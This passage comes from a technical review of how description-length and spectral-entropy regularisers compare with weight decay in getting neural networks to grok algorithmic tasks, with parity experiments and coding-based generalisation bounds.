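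The counts are also too high to guarantee generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound in which the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most about $\sqrt{K/2n}$, where $K$ is the complexity in bits and $n$ is the number of training examples. With 20% of the table, $n$ is about 2,550, so the bound is informative only if the network fits into less than about 640 bytes. A plain list of the training answers takes about 2,200 bytes. No network in the study was small enough, although those trained with the new regulariser came closest.

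### Penalising spectral entropy

To make networks simpler, DeMoss and colleagues added a penalty on spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread. If $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value in their sum, the spectral entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\ln\bar\sigma_i,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective rank. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of them holds 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 changes neither number, so this penalty responds to the shape of the matrix and ignores its norm. It can therefore still simplify a matrix that feeds into a normalisation layer, where weight decay mainly changes the effective learning rate.

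They combined the penalty with random noise, which they added to every weight each time the network computed its outputs. The noise limits how precisely the network can use a weight. A simple formula shows why this matters. A positive weight of at most $r$ with precision $\delta$ can hold

$$\log_2\frac{r}{\delta}$$

bits. With $r = 1$ and $\delta = 1/1024$, that is 10 bits. Halving the range cuts the largest possible squared weight by 75% but saves only one bit, whereas a precision of 1/32 saves five bits and leaves the range alone. Weight decay acts on the range, and noise acts on the precision. Musat's theorem, which ties the smallest norm to the shortest program, simply assumes a fixed precision.

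Networks trained with the full regulariser had the lowest effective rank and the smallest compressed size in the study, lower than those trained with weight decay alone. Both methods eventually produced networks that generalised on all four operations, so final test accuracy did not distinguish them. A network that already fills in the whole table correctly cannot become more accurate by having a shorter description.

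DeMoss and colleagues compared weight decay alone with a regulariser that combined the spectral entropy penalty, the noise and AdamW's weight decay, so the comparison doesn't show that the entropy penalty caused the smaller size. They list a single decay strength, 1, for their experiments, and a different strength might have given smaller networks without any new penalty.

The apparent simplifying effect of weight decay also depends on how simplicity is measured. When DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights but left out the low-rank step, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall in file size disappeared for networks trained with weight decay alone on addition and subtraction. Weight decay may therefore simplify networks partly by lowering their rank, which fits the theory that an L2 penalty on matrices multiplied together favours a low-rank product.

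### Low rank is not enough

Other experiments suggest that a network can compress its activations without generalising. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured the spectral entropy of a transformer's activations instead of its weights. This entropy is low when the activations are concentrated in a few directions. It fell below a threshold in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps before the network generalised. The entropy also collapsed in feed-forward networks, but those networks did not generalise.

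Conversely, a network that has generalised does not seem to need further compression to stay accurate. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), weight decay continued to lower a network's norm after it had generalised on a balanced-bracket task, but the network kept its accuracy when the experimenters removed the decay.

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) tests low rank more directly. Ordinary decay shrinks all of a matrix's singular values by the same fraction, whereas Li's method subtracts the same amount from each, so the small ones reach zero first. Trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, a transformer with low-rank decay passed 95% held-out accuracy within 3,000 steps, while one with ordinary decay was still below 50%.

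Li compared the two methods at six strengths and eleven training fractions, a much wider comparison than DeMoss and colleagues made. However, the strengths went only up to 0.05, and ordinary decay worked best at the strong end of that range. Manir and Rupa's one-layer transformers generalised with an AdamW decay of 0.1 but not with 0.01, so Li's sweep may have stopped just where ordinary decay starts to work well. Li also notes that the results still need repeating with several random seeds.

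### An objective that approaches the shortest program

Low rank and low precision are only two of the ways a network can be simple. Its weights might also follow a pattern that a short loop could generate. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues looked for an objective that rewards every regularity a program could express.

They start from the usual two-part total, the bits for the network plus the bits for the data given the network. The number of bits for the network depends on a prior, which assigns short codes to the weight settings it considers likely. A poor prior can make a simple rule expensive. Shaw and colleagues call a family of such objectives asymptotically optimal if its lowest total is never much longer than the best total any program could give within the same limits on time and memory:

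$$\min_h L_R(h) \;\le\; \min_f\big[K_R(f) + \ell(f)\big] + c.$$

Here $L_R(h)$ is the total for a transformer with weights $h$ under limits $R$. $K_R(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ within those limits, and $\ell(f)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the data given $f$. The constant $c$ does not depend on the data or the limits.

The proof constructs a transformer that runs programs. Extra input tokens store the program in their adjustable embeddings, and the other weights form an interpreter for it. The program can run for more steps if the transformer has more layers, and extra tokens give it more memory. The inequality follows if the prior counts one bit for each bit of the program and a fixed number of bits for the interpreter.

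The guarantee is strongest for complex data, where $c$ becomes negligible, but on a small task it can allow serious mistakes. The wrong probability in the earlier $a^nb^n$ example added only about 25 bits, and an interpreter could easily be longer than that.

### Making the objective differentiable

Gradient descent cannot use a code that counts whole bits of a program, so Shaw and colleagues replaced fixed weights with probability distributions. Each weight has its own distribution, and a prior describes what the receiver expects before learning anything about the network. The new objective is

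$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \text{expected bits for the data},$$

where $\beta$ is the network's distribution, $\alpha$ is the prior, and the KL divergence measures how much information it takes to get from the prior to the network. Suppose the prior gives a weight an equal chance of being 1 or -1. Fixing the weight at 1 then takes one bit. If the weight does not matter, the network can leave it at the prior's random value, which takes no bits at all.

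Many weights share the same prior, a mixture of several bell curves whose positions and widths the network learns. This encourages weights to cluster around a few values. For example, if 900 of 1,000 weights equal 0, 50 equal 1 and 50 equal -1, a suitable mixture can encode them all in about 570 bits, plus a little to describe the mixture itself. An L2 penalty corresponds to a single fixed bell curve, which cannot reward clusters in this way. Shaw and colleagues proved that their mixture version is still asymptotically optimal if the layers share their weights.

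### Parity from two starting points

Shaw and colleagues tested the differentiable objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40. They trained two transformers from random weights, one on the data loss alone and one on description length. They also trained a third on description length, but started it from weights that a compiler had produced from an exact program for parity.

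| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Data loss only | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks answered every training string correctly, but only the constructed one worked on longer strings. Its description was about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network trained from random weights under the same objective.

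This is strong evidence that the search failed. The training answers are single bits, so sending all of them without a network takes about 100,000 bits. A transformer that ignored its input would have scored about 28 times better than the one the optimiser found. A failed search is enough to explain why training didn't produce the program, without any adjustment to the objective.

In the formal-language experiments with weight decay, by contrast, a flawed network often scored better on the objective than a correct one. In the parity experiment, the exact program had by far the lower total of the two solutions, and a better search might have found it. Telling a failure of the objective from a failure of the search requires comparing the scores of a known solution and a trained one, which an experiment that starts only from random weights cannot do.

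The experiment does not prove that the constructed network minimises the objective. A shorter network might exist that fits the training strings but fails on longer ones. The constructed network is also not exact for every length, because its program handles one symbol per layer and the transformer has 42 layers. The test stopped at 40 symbols.

To find out why the search failed, Shaw and colleagues studied a network with only 148 weights that had to copy four bits from input to output. Even then, training from random weights reached a total of 337 bits at best, compared with 99 for a hand-built network. The prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. The weights start out spread around zero, so a broad peak fits them well at first, and training then does little to pull them into clusters. Switching from Adam to plain SGD on parity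 did not help either. SGD fitted the data much worse and scored 49.6% on longer strings.

### The price of a better measure

Description-length penalties differ most in how hard they are to minimise. Abudy and colleagues needed a genetic search and very small networks because encoding weights as fractions gives no useful gradient. Shaw and colleagues used a penalty with a useful gradient, but training then has to estimate the total description length from random samples of the weights, and in their experiments it still failed to find short solutions. Spectral entropy is easier to minimise, although computing singular values at every step is slow for large matrices. Li avoids this by approximating the low-rank update with a few matrix multiplications.

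Any practical count of the bits needed to describe a network also depends on the code used. Writing weights as fractions makes 1/10 shorter than 1117/50,000, while rounding them to a coarse enough grid makes both short. DeMoss and colleagues use one grid spacing for the whole network, so rescaling a ReLU unit can change the count even though it leaves the function unchanged. The weights that shrink may need a finer grid, which lengthens the code for all the others. The choice of language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant number of bits, but that constant is negligible only for very complex objects.

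Sending the training answers in blocks avoids having to choose a code for the weights. The sender and receiver train identical networks on the blocks already sent, then use them to encode and decode the next block. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measured how many more bits this takes than encoding all the answers with the final network. On two standard datasets of small photographs, the number of extra bits and the generalisation error had a correlation above 0.9.

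They did not test algorithmic tasks, where grokking could make the total depend heavily on how long the network trained on each block. Before a network groks, it can be confidently wrong about the next block. A right answer that it gives a probability of one in a million takes 20 bits to encode, compared with 6.8 for guessing modulo 113.

Even a perfect search under a good code can choose the wrong rule if the training set is too small. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the example of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two can be shorter than one that counts, so MDL may select the list, which rejects every longer valid string. With strings of up to 40 symbols, the list would have 20 entries and 420 symbols, and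 the counting rule would probably be shorter. MDL needs enough data to make the list longer than the general rule, just as weight decay needs enough data to favour the general solution in modular addition.

### How fair are the comparisons with weight decay?

None of these methods has yet faced weight decay at its best:

| Method | Can gradient descent minimise it directly? | Algorithmic tasks tested | Comparison with weight decay or L2 |
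|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy with noise and decay (DeMoss and colleagues) | Yes | Four operations modulo 113 | Decay alone, at one strength |
| Low-rank decay (Li) | Yes | Addition modulo 97 | Six strengths, none above 0.05 |
| Fraction code (Abudy and colleagues) | No | Six small formal languages | One L2 result per task and search method |
| Learned mixture code (Shaw and colleagues) | Yes, but training missed short solutions | Parity and copying four bits | None |

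Weight decay was useful only within a narrow range of strengths in Manir and Rupa's feed-forward networks. Almost any alternative can therefore look better when compared with weight decay whose strength hasn't been tuned.

For the fraction code, poor tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the flawed networks in Abudy and colleagues' searches had a lower data loss and a smaller L2 norm than the exact network. The choice among simple penalties also matters. In their architecture search, L1 gave a smaller test error than L2 on all six tasks and a shorter description on five. On $a^nb^n$, the excess test error was 0.2% with L1 and 11.4% with L2. Each result came from a single run, and MDL still gave shorter descriptions than L1 on every task.

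Shaw and colleagues scaled up the constructed network's weights to saturate its tanh units, much as a counting LSTM needs large weights to saturate its gates. An L2 penalty might therefore favour a network that fails on longer strings over this one. Computing the L2-penalised loss of both networks over a range of penalty strengths would show whether the weight-decay objective is also wrong for parity. This comparison is missing for their method, and it would require neither further training nor better optimisers.
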